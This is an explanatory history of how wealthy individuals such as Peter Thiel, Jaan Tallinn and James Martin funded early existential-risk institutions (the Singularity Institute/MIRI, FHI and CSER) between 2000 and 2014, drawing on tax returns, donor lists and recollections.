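# Early individual patrons of existential-risk research, 2000 to 2014

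## Existential-risk research before large foundations funded it

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. It took shape as a field in the early 2000s. Until about 2014, much of its money came from a few wealthy individuals, whose best-known gifts went to three institutions.

The Singularity Institute, a US charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, set out to create "Friendly AI", meaning very capable AI designed to have goals that are good for humans. Its main patron was the technology investor Peter Thiel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a multidisciplinary research group at the University of Oxford, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. FHI's main patron was the IT entrepreneur James Martin. The Centre for the Study of Existential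 Risk (CSER), founded at the University of Cambridge in 2012, works mainly on dangers from human technology. Its main patron was Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.

### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition is Bostrom's. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity together give six boxes, which Bostrom filled with examples:

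| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." This includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation after which the survivors never regain modern technology, or a world government stable enough to stop all progress for good. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not count, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan for the same reason.

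"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term than "existential risk", and people have used it loosely. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a 2008 book of that name, which set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by the risk researcher Seth Baum (2009). The Second World War meets that threshold but was not an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short survey by the grantmaking project that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the term more strictly, only for events bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course. CSER's founders narrowed "existential risk" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that arise from human technology, as the philosopher Huw Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. Asteroids and volcanoes fell outside the centre's focus because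 Price thought them better studied and arguably less dangerous.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Open Philanthropy quoted second-hand, gave a reason to treat extinction as a separate category from other catastrophes. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the gap between the wars was larger, because only the second would also end human history, which could otherwise be very long. His argument assumes that it is bad if future people never exist. Some philosophers deny this, and for them the case for treating extinction separately is much weaker.

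### Institutions and first gifts, 2000 to 2014

The dates below for the Singularity Institute come from a wiki chronology, Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The date for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, comes from its co-founder, Baum (2015), in *I am Seth Baum, AMA!*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute |
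| April 2001 | The Singularity Institute obtains tax-exempt status and begins to accept donations |
| 2002 | Eric Klien founds the Lifeboat Foundation in Nevada |
| 2005 | James Martin's gift to Oxford creates a new school, which funds FHI |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Peter Thiel matches $100,000 of donations to the Singularity Institute |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offer the Singularity Institute a match of up to $125,000 |
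| 2011 | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett found the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn found CSER, with seed money from Tallinn |
| 2012 | László Szombatfalvy gives about 500 million Swedish kronor to start the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm |
| March 2014 | Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others found the Future of Life Institute |

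Open Philanthropy estimated in February 2014 that the organisations working on global catastrophic risk in general, rather than on one danger such as nuclear war, had combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. FHI and MIRI were the largest, at about $1.1 million each. CSER had one employee, whom it shared with FHI.

GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) estimated US philanthropic spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. GiveWell knew of no other global catastrophic risk on which philanthropists spent more than single-digit millions. It acknowledged that these were impressions from a quick search, but the gaps are large enough to remain even if the estimates were well off.

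### Why ordinary funders stayed away

In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He blamed the newness of the technologies involved, the "unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative nature of the subject" and a reluctance to think about something so depressing.

The lack of a home discipline made existential-risk research harder to fund. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), observed in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious department to put it in. At the beginning FHI had none of these. Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that he had to look for people willing to work without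 a settled method.

Data were also scarce, though less so for natural dangers. Astronomers can count asteroids, and the length of time humans have survived is evidence about natural extinction risk. GiveWell gave an example: if humans had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving 300,000 years would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%, so the natural risk is probably lower than that. This inference is weaker than it looks, because humans could make it only if they had survived. No such record exists for engineered pathogens or very capable AI. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he presented that figure as a subjective opinion, and grant reviewers who disagreed had no dataset to check it against.

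Few established scholars were willing to vouch for the subject. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) recalled that the danger of AI escaping human control was "a fringe topic" when he met Tallinn in 2011, and that Tallinn may have been the first person he had met who took it seriously. Price arranged for a Cambridge policy centre to invite Tallinn to lecture in February 2012, and some of its staff worried that the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of CSER, Price argued that if the risks were real, it was an added danger that "sociological reasons" kept them outside "serious" investigation.

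Outside universities, the problem was incentives. Most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to future generations, who cannot vote or complain, and the rest is spread thinly over everyone alive. No group gains enough to lobby for the work. GiveWell cited this as a reason that insurers and governments in rich countries gave such risks little attention, and that a philanthropist, who can wait decades for a result, might be better placed to address them. It also saw a serious drawback. A donor who pays to prevent something that has never happened would struggle to tell whether the money had made any difference.

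Nearly all this testimony comes from people who wanted the field to grow, and none comes from a research council explaining why it rejected an application. Another possible explanation for the neglect, less flattering to the field, is that funders considered the subject and judged it unpromising. On AI, at least, that view had expert support. GiveWell reported that most academic AI researchers seemed not to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. Its own staff disagreed about how to interpret this. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked whether so little was being done because people had good reason to be confident or because nobody had looked properly, and he leaned towards the second explanation.

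Ordinary funders paid for related subjects that had a recognisable customer, but money for research on existential risk itself was hard to find. The European Union funded FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008, and NASA tracked asteroids. Sandberg wrote that FHI set out to produce the "deliverables" the EU project required while keeping some protected space for the questions its researchers cared about most.

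### Patrons and other funders

From here on, "patron" means an individual who funds an institution from a personal fortune, directly or through a foundation they control. Thiel therefore counts as a patron even when the money comes from the Thiel Foundation.

A staffed foundation may also spend one family's money, but it differs from an individual patron in who chooses what to fund. GiveWell and its partner, the foundation Good Ventures, had employees who compared possible causes by importance, tractability and "crowdedness" (how much attention others already gave them), and published their reasoning. A patron can decide in an informal conversation. This makes patrons quicker and more willing to back unusual projects, but they usually leave a thinner record of their reasons.

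Between 2013 and 2016, the reinsurer Amlin paid the Future of Humanity Institute £0.9 million to study a risk to Amlin's own industry. Insurers all relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophe, so a flaw shared by those models could cause the whole industry to fail at once. Anders Sandberg considered the research useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute.

Public research councils normally invite applications and ask other scholars to judge them. This makes funding decisions less arbitrary, but it also favours subjects that already have qualified judges. The European Research Council awarded the Future of Humanity Institute €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty, but only after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the institute well known.

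### Four kinds of gift

Operating support pays an organisation's running costs. If a donor gives a charity $100,000 without tying it to a project, the charity can spend $70,000 on salaries and $30,000 on rent, and can change that split during the year.

An endowment is capital that the recipient invests so that the returns pay for work year after year. At a 4% return, £10 million yields £400,000 a year and the original sum stays intact.

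Seed funding is a first, temporary sum that lets an institution exist long enough to raise other money. A gift of £150,000 might pay one organiser £50,000 a year for three years while they apply for grants.

A matching gift is a pledge to add a set amount for each dollar that other donors give, up to a limit. Under a one-for-one match capped at $100,000, the matching donor adds $60,000 if others give $60,000, but only $100,000 if they give $150,000.

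A gift can fit more than one of these descriptions. Matching describes how a donor releases the money, so a matching gift may well serve as operating support. FHI's first grant came from Martin's very large benefaction to Oxford, but from the institute's side it looked like seed funding. Ough calls it a seed grant, enough to pay a few people for three years.

### What the records can show

A US charity reports its income, spending and purpose each year on a tax return called Form 990. Charities fill in the form soon after the year ends, so it is the best evidence of an organisation's size and official purpose at the time. Timelines used the Singularity Institute's returns to trace a change in the institute's stated mission, from creating a Friendly, self-improving AI (the wording until 2006) to making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact (the wording from 2013).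 The returns are much less useful for identifying donors, because US law lets a public charity withhold their names from the published copy.

Donor lists fill part of that gap, but they are easy to misread. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and Tallinn with $1,631,447. These totals are nearly equal but cover different periods. Thiel's support began with the match of December 2005 and ended in 2015, according to Timelines, whereas Tallinn appears among donors who have given in the past five years. The list does not date individual gifts, so it cannot show how much of Tallinn's total came before 2014. His figure also includes "matching funds leveraged", so some of the money credited to him may have come from someone else.

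The institute's donor list includes only people who gave at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised, so it can leave out early patrons. It does not include Brian and Sabine Atkins, who co-founded the charity and helped fund its early years.

University announcements are useful sources on founders, aims and the public arguments of the time, but they can omit funding. The University of Cambridge's article on the proposed CSER describes Tallinn as a software engineer and co-founder, but gives no sum and does not mention him as a donor.

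Later recollections include motives and chance meetings that official documents leave out, but they are less precise. According to FHI lore, Bostrom happened to sit next to Martin at an Oxford dinner for major donors, but Ough warns that the details are hazy after twenty years. Even accounts given soon after the events can vary slightly. Price wrote in a 2013 essay that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price told the same story in the Cambridge announcement, but in that version Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, thought the AI accident was more likely.

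Sandberg, who describes his history as neither unbiased nor complete, divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100%, so they leave out the European Union's money and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. Those sums may have gone through other accounts, or Sandberg may have counted only core funding. In either case, 60% is probably too high an estimate of the Martin School's share of everything FHI's researchers had to spend.

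## Operating support: the Atkinses, Thiel and the Singularity Institute

### The Atkinses and the first years

The Singularity Institute's first patrons were two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of that year's Wikipedia article on the institute. The third founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a 20-year-old writer on artificial intelligence.

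The "singularity" in the charity's name is a predicted moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and begins to improve itself. At first the founders meant to bring it about themselves. *Singularity Institute receives tax exempt status*, a 2001 notice from the Foresight Institute, describes their long-term plan to design, build and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself. The first donors were therefore paying for an engineering project, although Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers" in 2003.

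The amount the Atkinses gave is unknown. On its early website, in a passage that Timelines reproduces, the institute described itself as "funded solely by individual donors" and gave no names or sums. The best clues to how it spent the early donations come from Brandon Reinhart, who had no connection with the institute and was considering donating in spring 2011. Reinhart downloaded the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and published a summary, *SIAI - An Examination* (2011), which replaced an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011).

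Yudkowsky had no salary from 2002 to 2005. The institute instead paid him research grants for work that it described in its returns as "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity". It also stated that no public funds had gone into these grants, because Yudkowsky was an officer of the charity. This most likely means that somebody close to the institute gave money specifically for the grants, separately from ordinary donations. The Atkinses are the obvious candidates, but Reinhart named no donor. If they did pay for the grants, they were funding one man's research and not, strictly speaking, operating support, though the distinction made little practical difference in a charity with one researcher.

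In those years Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and a long paper on how general intelligence might be organised. In 2003 he published a popular introduction to Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of changing beliefs in response to evidence. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very capable AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

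In July 2001 the institute also announced Flare, a programming language meant to help in building a superhuman AI, and put Dmitriy Myshkin in charge of its development. By 2003 it had cancelled the project. Eight years later its staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that Yudkowsky had been creating Flare and had decided it "was the wrong problem to be solving", according to Karnofsky's notes of the interview. Flare's cost is unknown, but it may have been low because so few people were involved.

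Volunteers did much of the other work. The institute appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. It held about $32,450 at the end of that year. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where technology investors were easier to meet. One reader of Reinhart's draft suspected that the institute would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta. That is a guess, but Thiel's first recorded gift came less than eleven months after the move.

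### Thiel's gifts, year by year

Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, first supported the institute by offering to match other donors' gifts, up to $100,000, from 20 December 2005. Other donors had given the full $100,000 by 19 February 2006, so the drive raised $200,000, about six times what the institute had held at the end of 2004. The institute said it would spend the money on staff, a research fellow and a conference at Stanford University, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), another old copy of Wikipedia's article. Six days before the drive closed, Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors, which, unlike a board of directors, has no legal control over a charity.

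Sources differ on how much Thiel gave in 2007. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, which also copies Wikipedia, reports that he provided half of $400,000 in matching funds that May, which would be $200,000. Reinhart found $125,000 from Thiel for 2007 in the institute's tax returns. Charities can withhold donors' names, but the institute's filing for 2009 included its large donors from the previous few years. Thiel may have paid part of the match in another year, or other donors may have given too little to claim all of it. The lower figure is safer because it comes from a record of money received.

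No figures are available for 2008 or 2009. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 "over the last year", out of the institute's total income of $500,000 to $700,000. Both parties treated these figures as rough estimates.

The gift for 2014 has the most reliable source, the Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015). The foundation paid the institute, by then called MIRI, $250,000 that year, about 3% of the $8 million it paid out in grants. It also gave $600,000 to the SENS Foundation, which works on ageing; $500,000 to Newbigin House of Studies, a religious college; and $216,983 to the Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea.

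| Period | Amount from Thiel or his foundation | Kind of gift |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Match, claimed in full |
| Rest of 2006 | Unknown | |
| 2007 | $125,000 | Recorded gift; the match he reportedly offered was $200,000 |
| 2008 | Unknown | |
| 2009 | Unknown | |
| About February 2010 to February 2011 | $250,000 | Staff estimate |
| Rest of 2011 | Unknown | |
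| 2012 | Unknown | |
| 2013 | Unknown | |
| 2014 | $250,000 | "General Grant" |
| 2015 | Unknown | Last year of support |
| Total on MIRI's donor list | $1,627,000 | |

The dated gifts add up to $725,000, which leaves $902,000, more than half of the $1,627,000 total, without dates. Spread evenly over 2008, 2009, 2011 to 2013 and 2015, the undated money would come to about $150,000 a year. That is plausible given the size of the dated gifts, but the actual amounts may have varied much more from year to year. The total is listed under the foundation's name, so it may leave out money that Thiel gave personally.

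The foundation's label for the 2014 gift, "Thiel Foundation General Grant", is consistent with operating support but is not strong evidence of it. The foundation had other labels for its special programmes, such as Breakout Labs for young science companies and "20u20" for its fellowships for young people. It seems to have used "General" for everything else, including $350,000 to a production company, Helen Whitney Productions, presumably for a particular film. The institute's behaviour is better evidence. It changed projects repeatedly while Thiel was giving, and nothing in its returns or in its staff's account to Karnofsky suggests that it needed his permission.

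### Other large donors

In 2007, Robert Zahra gave $123,000, nearly as much as Thiel's recorded gift, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Together the three men gave $323,000, most of that year's donations. Cartmell's lifetime total on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's donor list is $146,700, about half of which he gave in 2007. Zahra, like the Atkinses, is not on the list.

In December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, co-founder of the company Linc Global, announced their month-long, one-for-one match of up to $125,000. A full match would have brought in $250,000 altogether, as much as Thiel was giving in a year. Evans stayed involved with the institute, and by 2014 he was chairman of its board. His total on the donor list has reached $639,196.

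The matches were also a way to find smaller donors. Reinhart had expected many small gifts from enthusiasts and was surprised that a few people supplied most of the money. Members of the institute told him that 2010 had been its best year so far for both the amount given and the number of donors. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created the digital currency system Ripple, gave about $500,000 worth of its currency, XRP.

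### From grants and volunteers to salaries

Donations rose sharply in 2006, and officers' pay rose with them. From that year the institute reported Yudkowsky's pay as a salary, which it raised by 20% in 2008. The tax return for 2009 showed $95,550, but Yudkowsky said that the payroll company had counted his January 2010 pay in the wrong year, and that $84,000 sounded right.

In February 2011 staff gave Karnofsky a list of salaries. Yudkowsky earned $80,000; Michael Vassar, president since 2009, $60,000; Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, about $50,000; and Anna Salamon, a researcher, $36,000. These were modest salaries for the Bay Area, and Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. Some readers of Reinhart's draft were less sympathetic, and one argued that a man who asked others to give up part of their income to save the world ought to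 live more cheaply himself.

The four salaries came to $226,000 a year. The other big cost was the Visiting Fellows Program, which the institute set up in 2009, a year after its first summer internships. Students and other young researchers worked with the staff for a few months in exchange for room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year. Staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself, because participants later donated.

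The programme's output is harder to judge. Reinhart reproduced the institute's list of ten papers and talks for 2009, four of which were talks by the institute's staff at its own conference. Most of the others went to outside meetings on computing and philosophy, including papers on arms control and on machine ethics by Carl Shulman and others. This was a respectable start for young researchers without the support of an academic department, but a small output for an organisation that spent several hundred thousand dollars a year. The fellowships in that form ended in March 2011, and a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced them.

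In 2014 the institute paid Yudkowsky $103,120 and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, $67,000, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures from its tax returns. It also paid other staff $253,532, whereas in 2010 it had reported no wages for anyone except officers.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute's best-known activity in these years was the Singularity Summit, a conference it founded in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had done much to popularise the idea of a singularity. About 1,300 people attended the first summit, at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Thiel moderated it, and the matching drive he had backed three months earlier helped to pay for it.

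The second Summit, in September 2007, cost $101,577. It seems to have charged admission, although Reinhart wrote that the Summits were free until 2008. The Singularity Institute's mailing-list announcement, *The Singularity Summit 2007*, advertised 17 speakers over two days in San Francisco at $50 a ticket. Reinhart's own digest also says the institute first earned income from the conference in 2007.

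The 2008 Summit took place in San Jose. The speakers included Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, and two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another speaker, the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, praised the organisation afterwards in *Singularity Summit 2008* (Modha, 2008) and thanked Emerson and four others by name, along with "other volunteers". The institute had salaried officers by then but evidently still relied on unpaid help for its largest event.

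The Summit moved to New York in 2009 and returned to San Francisco in 2010, when it made a small surplus. From then on, it cost donors nothing. The institute's programme income, which at the time came entirely from the Summit, was $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012.

Staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent about $500,000 a year, but its return for 2010 shows $644,669. The staff had probably left out the Summit because it paid for itself. If the Summit cost slightly less than the $158,891 it earned, everything else cost about $490,000.

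Reinhart considered the Summit the institute's clearest success. It attracted coverage in *Time*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science*, brought possible donors together and made the subject seem less strange. This doesn't show that it reduced any risk, and Reinhart partly acknowledged as much by noting that conferences are hard to judge. Timelines quotes a claim about a later effect that is easier to trace, that the Summits played "a key causal role" in interesting Max Tegmark in the subject, and so in the founding of the Future of Life Institute.

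In December 2012 the institute sold its Summit conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation. Some supporters thought the conference had little to do with the institute's purpose, and one of them, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale, saying the Summit had always been "off-topic".

### The 2009 theft

In November 2009 Amy Willey, who had arrived at the institute as an intern in September, discovered that somebody had been stealing from it. The institute made her its chief compliance officer in December and its chief operating officer in April 2010.

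The loss came to $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel's recorded gift for 2007, though police at first put it at $51,000. The institute blamed a contractor in its tax return, but in 2012 it wrote that two former employees had taken the money.

According to the next year's return, the institute ended 2010 with $439,831 after a surplus of $270,229, so it must have begun that year with about $169,600. Without the theft it would have had about $288,400, so the thieves had taken roughly two-fifths of its reserves. At the 2010 rate of spending, the remaining money would have lasted a little over three months, instead of more than five.

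The institute did not have to shrink, because donors kept giving. Its gross receipts were $631,794 in 2009, and donations alone reached $756,002 in 2010. One advantage of operating support over project money is that a charity can use it to cover a shortfall. But this also meant that later donors were in effect replacing money the institute had lost through poor supervision.

Recovering the money took years. The institute pressed criminal charges, partly to deter other thefts, and in 2012 won court judgments requiring both former employees to repay everything. By July of that year it had recovered several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser said there had been "so little monitoring of funds that $118k was stolen" before the institute noticed.

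Reinhart's readers pressed for details of what had changed. One commenter, who admitted not knowing everything about the new controls, wrote that board members could now watch the bank accounts online and reviewed transactions at their monthly meetings. By then three of the five board members were major recent donors, and the others were Vassar and Yudkowsky. The donors' oversight was an improvement, but because they already believed in the institute, they were better placed to notice missing money than to question the quality of its research.

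### The accounts from 2010 to 2014

ProPublica's figures begin in 2010. "Programme income" here mainly means ticket sales and sponsorship for the Summit, and "reserves" means year-end net assets.

| Year | Donations | Programme income | Total income | Spending | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
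| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $6,794 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |

The institute's total income includes $332,324 from selling assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. These amounts may include the sale price of the Summit, but ProPublica gives no breakdown. In 2014 the institute lost $129,329 on asset sales, so its total income was lower than its donations.

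In 2011 the institute's donations fell, its spending rose by almost half, and it ended the year with a small deficit. Reinhart had just advised it to save enough to cover a full year's costs. It managed this in 2013, when donations were double their 2011 level and spending fell by nearly half, partly because the Summit had ended. At the end of that year it had enough to cover about two and a half years of spending at the 2013 rate, compared with three months at the end of 2009.

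In February 2014, Open Philanthropy estimated MIRI's budget at about $1.1 million, but the institute spent about $700,000 in 2013 and $950,000 in 2014. It was a small charity even at the end of the period, and it was smaller still in most of the years when Thiel was its best-known supporter.

### Freedom to change course

Because the institute did not owe its donors a particular project, it could drop projects its leaders no longer believed in, as it first did with Flare. In 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI. Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, led the work, and Google funded 11 interns who joined that summer. Emerson left early in 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

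By February 2011 Vassar had a new plan, the "Persistent Problems Group", which would gather experts to make sense of confusing research on popular subjects such as diet. Staff told Karnofsky that the group would show that skill at "making sense of the world" existed. The plan was only loosely connected with the danger from AI, and it baffled some of Reinhart's readers. Two years later the institute changed direction again, cutting back its public outreach to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

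Yudkowsky's largest piece of work in these years was a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, later known as the Sequences, which he wrote until April 2009. The institute listed them among its accomplishments in its return for 2009, at a cost of $83,934, about the same as his salary. Other funding would have been hard to find, since a research council was unlikely to pay for blog posts, especially posts on human reasoning by someone whose stated subject was AI. The posts provided the first material for LessWrong, the discussion site that the institute launched in 2009, and many of the Visiting Fellows first heard of the institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky began a Harry Potter story about scientific thinking. When the institute asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first come across it, four named the story.

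Yudkowsky and his colleagues found readers, recruits and donors by methods that no funder would have written into a contract. The best argument for funding them without conditions is that it allowed them to try these methods. Staff explained to Karnofsky that it also let them keep a little money in reserve for conferences or for good people they might want to hire.

The drawback was a shortage of finished work. When Karnofsky asked why the institute had so few impressive achievements, staff replied that "we've done a lot of changing paths", and gave Flare as their example. The answer was honest, but an outsider could not tell whether the institute had changed its mind wisely or simply failed to finish. A donor who had paid specifically for Flare would have been owed a report on what went wrong, whereas a donor to general funds was owed only the annual return.

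The returns were a poor substitute. For 2002 to 2004, and again for 2008, the institute filed the short version of the form, which requires less detail. Reinhart found a gap of $70,179 between the balance at the end of 2005 and the balance at the start of 2006, and traced it to about $72,000 of programme costs that the institute had apparently not deducted. No money was missing, but nobody seems to have pointed out the error publicly for five years. The returns were also easy to misread, even for a careful reader. In his first draft, Reinhart counted Yudkowsky's 2009 pay twice and reported it as about $180,000. Before Yudkowsky corrected the figure, one donor called it the worst thing he had ever learned about the institute.

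Reinhart soon lost his detachment. He admitted that his research had convinced him that giving to the institute was worthwhile, and he called its use of money "highly efficient" in the same article that described the theft. He now appears on the donor list with $50,050. He asked the institute to itemise its programme costs and say more about its researchers' work, but he could not make it comply.

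Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011, the month Reinhart published his first draft. He later wrote that he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate then, "because I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty". This is strong evidence, since he was running the institute when he wrote it. It is also slightly self-serving, because his own record would look better if things had been worse before him.

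Operating support probably worsened the lack of scrutiny, but it was not the only cause. A grant for a named project would have forced the institute to explain why it had abandoned Flare or OpenCog, but preventing embezzlement would still have required someone to check the bank statements.

The Singularity Institute later improved its management while continuing to accept general operating support. In its 2011 strategic plan, it promised to become more transparent and effective. The earliest report listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* is an independent accountant's review for 2012, and full audits, which are more thorough, begin with 2016. By 2014 the institute had outside accountants and more than two years' spending in reserve, and Thiel's foundation still made it a general grant that year.

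## Endowment: James Martin, the Oxford school and the Future of Humanity Institute

Peter Thiel gave directly to the charity he wanted to support, whereas James Martin's money reached the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) through the University of Oxford. Martin gave the university capital, which it used to create a research school, and the school gave FHI a three-year grant that it later extended. The endowment was permanent, but FHI never owned any part of it.

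### How Martin made his money

Martin, the only child of a clerical worker, grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, a small town in the English Midlands, and won a scholarship to study physics at Keble College, Oxford. While there, he sat in on lectures by the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Isaiah Berlin, according to an obituary in The Valley Reporter, a newspaper from the part of Vermont where he once lived.

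In 1959 Martin joined IBM, which sent him to New York to work on American Airlines' reservation system, the first commercial computer system to process transactions as they happened. In the mid-1960s he moved to IBM's in-house think tank and began writing textbooks. He published more than 60 with one publisher over the next 20 years. IBM did not normally let employees profit from royalties but made an exception for him.

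Martin made much of his fortune by explaining computers to business executives. In 1977 he took a year off from IBM to run seminars and write *The Wired Society*, in which he predicted that information networks would circle the world by 2000. He earned a million dollars that year, which convinced him to work for himself, according to his obituary in the *Independent*, *Dr James Martin* (Williamson 2013). He left IBM, moved to Bermuda and spent the next 25 years lecturing around the world. In 1981 he founded a consultancy in London, later called Headstrong, which grew into one of the leading international IT services companies.

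### What Martin wanted

The Valley Reporter dates Martin's concern about humanity's future to about 1990. Martin told a more dramatic story, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* (2013). On 12 September 2001 he gave a lecture in Hong Kong, which he had revised because of the previous day's attacks on the United States. The first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system. Martin said this made him realise that he should stop concentrating on the details of technology and turn to human survival. Both accounts may well be true, since he could have worried for a decade before deciding to act.

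About a year later, in Bermuda, Martin met John Hood, who later became Oxford's vice-chancellor. In the week of the school's launch, Martin told Garner (2005, *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*) that the idea for it came from that meeting. He had already paid for an institute at Oxford on science and civilisation, which the new school absorbed.

Martin probably gave to Oxford before he gave to a nuclear non-proliferation centre in Monterey, California, although the Valley Reporter describes the centre as his "first response" to his worries. Garner wrote in 2005 that Martin had given to no institution except Oxford, and Middlebury College, which ran the Monterey centre's parent institute, dates his endowed gift there to 2007.

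At the Oxford launch, Martin spoke of "risks and problems which could threaten the future of humanity itself", according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*. The newspaper's examples were climate change, ageing populations, inequality and epidemics. The school's website added food shortages, armed conflict, volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, according to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. Most of these would be terrible without threatening the survival of the species, although Martin's phrase sounds like a description of existential risk.

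Martin thought that academics had become too specialised and that humanity's largest problems needed people from several disciplines. He also told Garner that he wanted human solutions and not just technological ones, which was one reason he chose Oxford. He had spent much more of his life in America than in Britain, but he expected an American university to look for a technical fix.

His book *The Meaning of the 21st Century* came out in 2006, a year after the gift, so it explains his outlook but did not prompt the donation. It covers natural resources, the dangers and benefits of new technology, the risks of the coming century and the prospects for civilisation. In the preface Martin wrote, "We can create much grander civilizations or we could trigger a new Dark Age." He wanted to prevent both permanent and temporary collapse, so he did not need Bostrom's distinction between them.

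The two men's interests did overlap. Sandberg recalled that Martin saw this as a "make or break century", a view that suited the institute well. In 2006 Martin produced a documentary, probably the film version of his book, in which Bostrom appeared. By 2010 Martin accepted the theory of a technological singularity, according to *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, an interview for *Times Higher Education* (Newman, 2010). FHI's subject was one of many that interested him, and in the same interview he also discussed climate science, unemployment, top earners' pay and why people had become less happy since 1962.

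### The size and form of the gift

The reports of June 2005 put Martin's gift at £60 million. Williamson dates it to 2004, which is either a mistake or the date of a private agreement. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005), a short article in *Physics Today*, gave the sum as "£60 million ($100 million)". The pound was worth about $1.80 at the time, so £60 million was about $108 million, and $100 million was about £56 million. At least one of the figures must be rounded. The school itself later used $100 million.

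Other sterling figures come from converting the dollars at a different date. In 2010, when the pound was weaker, Newman gave the original endowment as £66 million. Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on FHI from a 2025 book, puts the 2005 gift at more than £70 million. That figure may also come from a later conversion, since $100 million is about £71 million at $1.40 to the pound, or it may include some of Martin's later giving. Nothing reported in 2005 supports it, so £60 million is the safer figure for the original gift.

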